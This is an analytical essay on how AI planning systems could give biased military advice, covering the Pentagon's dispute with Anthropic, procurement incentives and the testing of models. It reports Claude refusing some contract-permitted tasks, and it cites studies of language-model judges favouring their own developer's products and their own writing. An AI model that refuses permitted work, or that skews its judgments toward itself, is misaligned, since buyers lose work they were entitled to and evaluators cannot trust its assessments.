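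Few benchmarks deal with defence. In December 2025 CSIS counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models, up from 54 in 2022, and found that about 2 per cent concerned defence. Most of those were about cyberattacks or biological threats. Jensen and Atalan proposed a new set of military benchmarks. They wanted testers to judge models as they would junior staff officers and to look for biases such as excessive aggression. A limited search found no benchmark that measures whether a model favours one armed service over another.

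### What developers stand to gain

A company's revenue can depend on how a country plans to fight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven. A staff without such software could hardly work at that speed, so a doctrine built around that speed creates steady demand for products like Maven, and more of it than a doctrine that relied on fewer strikes would.

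The companies therefore have an organizational interest in the faster doctrine. For that interest to bias a model's advice, a company would have to tune the model towards plans that use its products, or buyers would have to keep choosing models that already tended to recommend such plans. Maven's success in winning users and the officials' targets don't show that either has happened. Government policy may be a more direct cause of a tilt towards AI. Under Hegseth's memo, exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy face a review of their funding.

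A preference for AI products also differs from parochialism between services. It would favour one service only if that service used more of the product in its way of fighting. A drone company might gain from a larger air force, for example, but a company selling the same planning software to every service would have little reason to care which one grew.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much money can be at stake. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the administration told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic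 Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that Anthropic warned this could cost it billions in lost business and damage to its reputation.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ.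 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic kept its restrictions even though dropping them would probably have protected its Pentagon revenue, so a developer doesn't always do what would win its next contract. But the restrictions may have helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers.

The appeals court's reasoning concerned what a developer could do to a model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. None of this is evidence that Claude gave biased military advice.

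The dispute also shows that buyers consider more than the quality of a system's plans. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June told agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the policy gives officials an incentive to choose suppliers that impose fewer limits. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that it could discourage companies from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon answers that elected governments, not private suppliers, should decide how to use lawful weapons.

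Choosing suppliers by their contract terms could change military advice by accident. If companies that accept any lawful use also made models that recommend force more often, dropping the other companies would make the remaining advice more forceful. There is no good evidence of such a link. In the CSIS benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were both less escalatory than three of the other models, but only one of their developers ended up on the Pentagon's list of suppliers.

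### Models that prefer their own output

The evidence is stronger for a narrower bias, in which models favour their own developer's products. In 2025 Kran and colleagues asked models from five companies questions that invited them to compare AI products, and reported that some did this. The answers show a preference but not whether the company intended it, since a model could also learn it from training text that often mentions the company's products.

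Models also tend to rate their own writing highly. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose its own answers about 10 per cent more often than human judges did, and an early Claude model chose its own about 25 per cent more often. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a general bias. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries of news articles, the more strongly it favoured them. All these models are now old, and neither study involved military plans.

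Model judges may favour their own writing without any loyalty to it. Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that model judges gave higher marks than people did to text the model found predictable, whoever had written it. A model usually finds its own writing predictable, so a preference for predictable text would look like favouritism towards itself.

A bias towards familiar text could matter in procurement because developers increasingly use language models to mark open-ended answers, as *SALUTE* does. Suppose the Navy plans with one company's model and the Army with another's, and a joint staff uses the Navy's model to mark both sets of plans. If that model gives familiar text higher marks, it will tend to favour the Navy's plans even with the services' names removed. A model trained on naval papers might do the same with any plan written in naval language. The joint staff would then be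 making parochial choices even though no one's career had rewarded the bias. No one has yet tested this with military plans, but it would be easy to have each company's model mark the same pairs of plans and compare the results.

### Careers one step earlier

People with careers are involved in almost all of this. An officer writes the metric, a programme manager needs the purchase to look successful, and a company's sales staff want their bonuses. Anyone who thinks parochialism requires careers can argue that AI has only moved the career incentives one step earlier. Hegseth's memo partly supports this objection. It puts one accountable leader in charge of each of seven priority projects, requires monthly demonstrations of progress to senior officials, and has the AI office rank other projects by speed and impact. The project leaders have good reason to prefer metrics on which their projects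 do well.

The objection holds for a Navy captain who writes a scoring rule that weights ships heavily because admirals will decide his next promotion. He is in the same position as the officer who writes a memo recommending his own service's option. Without the career stake, he would have written a different rule, and the Navy might have bought a different system.

The objection applies less well to company staff. A saleswoman who promotes a drone-heavy doctrine may be thinking of her bonus, but she holds no military rank and no promotion board can reward her. The objection covers her only if "human careers" includes every paid job, not just military careers. Reforming how officers are promoted would not change her incentive.

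Careers can also explain how a bias began without explaining why it continues. If the captain retires but his metric stays in use, every later version of the system will still have to score well on it.

Parochial bias can also arise in ways that need no career at any stage. An office may count flights because they are easy to count, and an unpaid volunteer with the same records would be tempted to do the same. A model used as a judge may rate familiar text more highly. A designer with no stake in either unit may divide a mission into local objectives that conflict, as in the case of the two network routers. The people in these cases probably have jobs, but the bias would arise in the same way if they didn't. People with careers build AI systems that give fair advice as well as ones that give biased advice, so the fact that the builders have careers doesn't show that careers cause the bias.

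An experiment could separate these explanations. A panel of serving officers and a panel of equally qualified outsiders with no job or contract at stake would each set the weight w for choosing between systems A and B. If the officers chose 0.7 and the outsiders chose 0.5, careers would explain part of the officers' weight, but both panels would buy A because both weights are above 0.45. If the outsiders chose 0.4 instead, they would buy B, and the parochial purchase of A would have depended on the officers' stakes.

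### Rival suppliers and independent tests

Competition between suppliers limits what any one developer can do. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies whose frontier models it authorises on its most secret networks. If one company's planner kept recommending that company's products, comparing its advice with different advice from a rival's planner on the same problem could reveal the pattern.

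Competition offers less protection when all rivals compete on the same metric, because each has reason to move toward whatever scores well on it. Having more competitors can even make the winner more extreme. If the buyer in the opening example had chosen among 21 versions that recommended between 40 and 60 per cent for ships, it would have bought the one that recommended 60.

Models from different companies may also make similar choices. In the crisis exercises that Solopova and colleagues ran, the models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral formed a cluster that often chose the same actions, while Grok and Qwen differed more. An armed force that bought from all four companies could therefore get fewer than four independent assessments.

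Independent testers could catch what competition misses, but the Pentagon has few of them. Kane and Chaudhry say it relies on benchmarks that the companies themselves provide. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half, and the office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance body, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the missed deadlines are a matter of record.

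The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarking a permanent part of military testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. The review aims to find flaws early enough to repair them.

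Independence alone won't remove a service's bias from the metric. Hegseth's memo makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI, mainly to exclude models with what he calls ideological tuning. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean for a model that recommends targeting priorities. The tests that Kane and Chaudhry propose would measure whether systems identify targets correctly, invent facts or resist attacks on their instructions. System A could pass all of these tests and still score lower than System B on the joint metric.

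A tester could deal with this by scoring each candidate under the Army's, the Air Force's and the joint staff's weights. If one system ranked first under all three, the buyer could choose it without settling the services' disagreement. But the ranking of Systems A and B reverses at a weight of 0.45, so someone with authority over both services would have to set the weight and justify it before the purchase.
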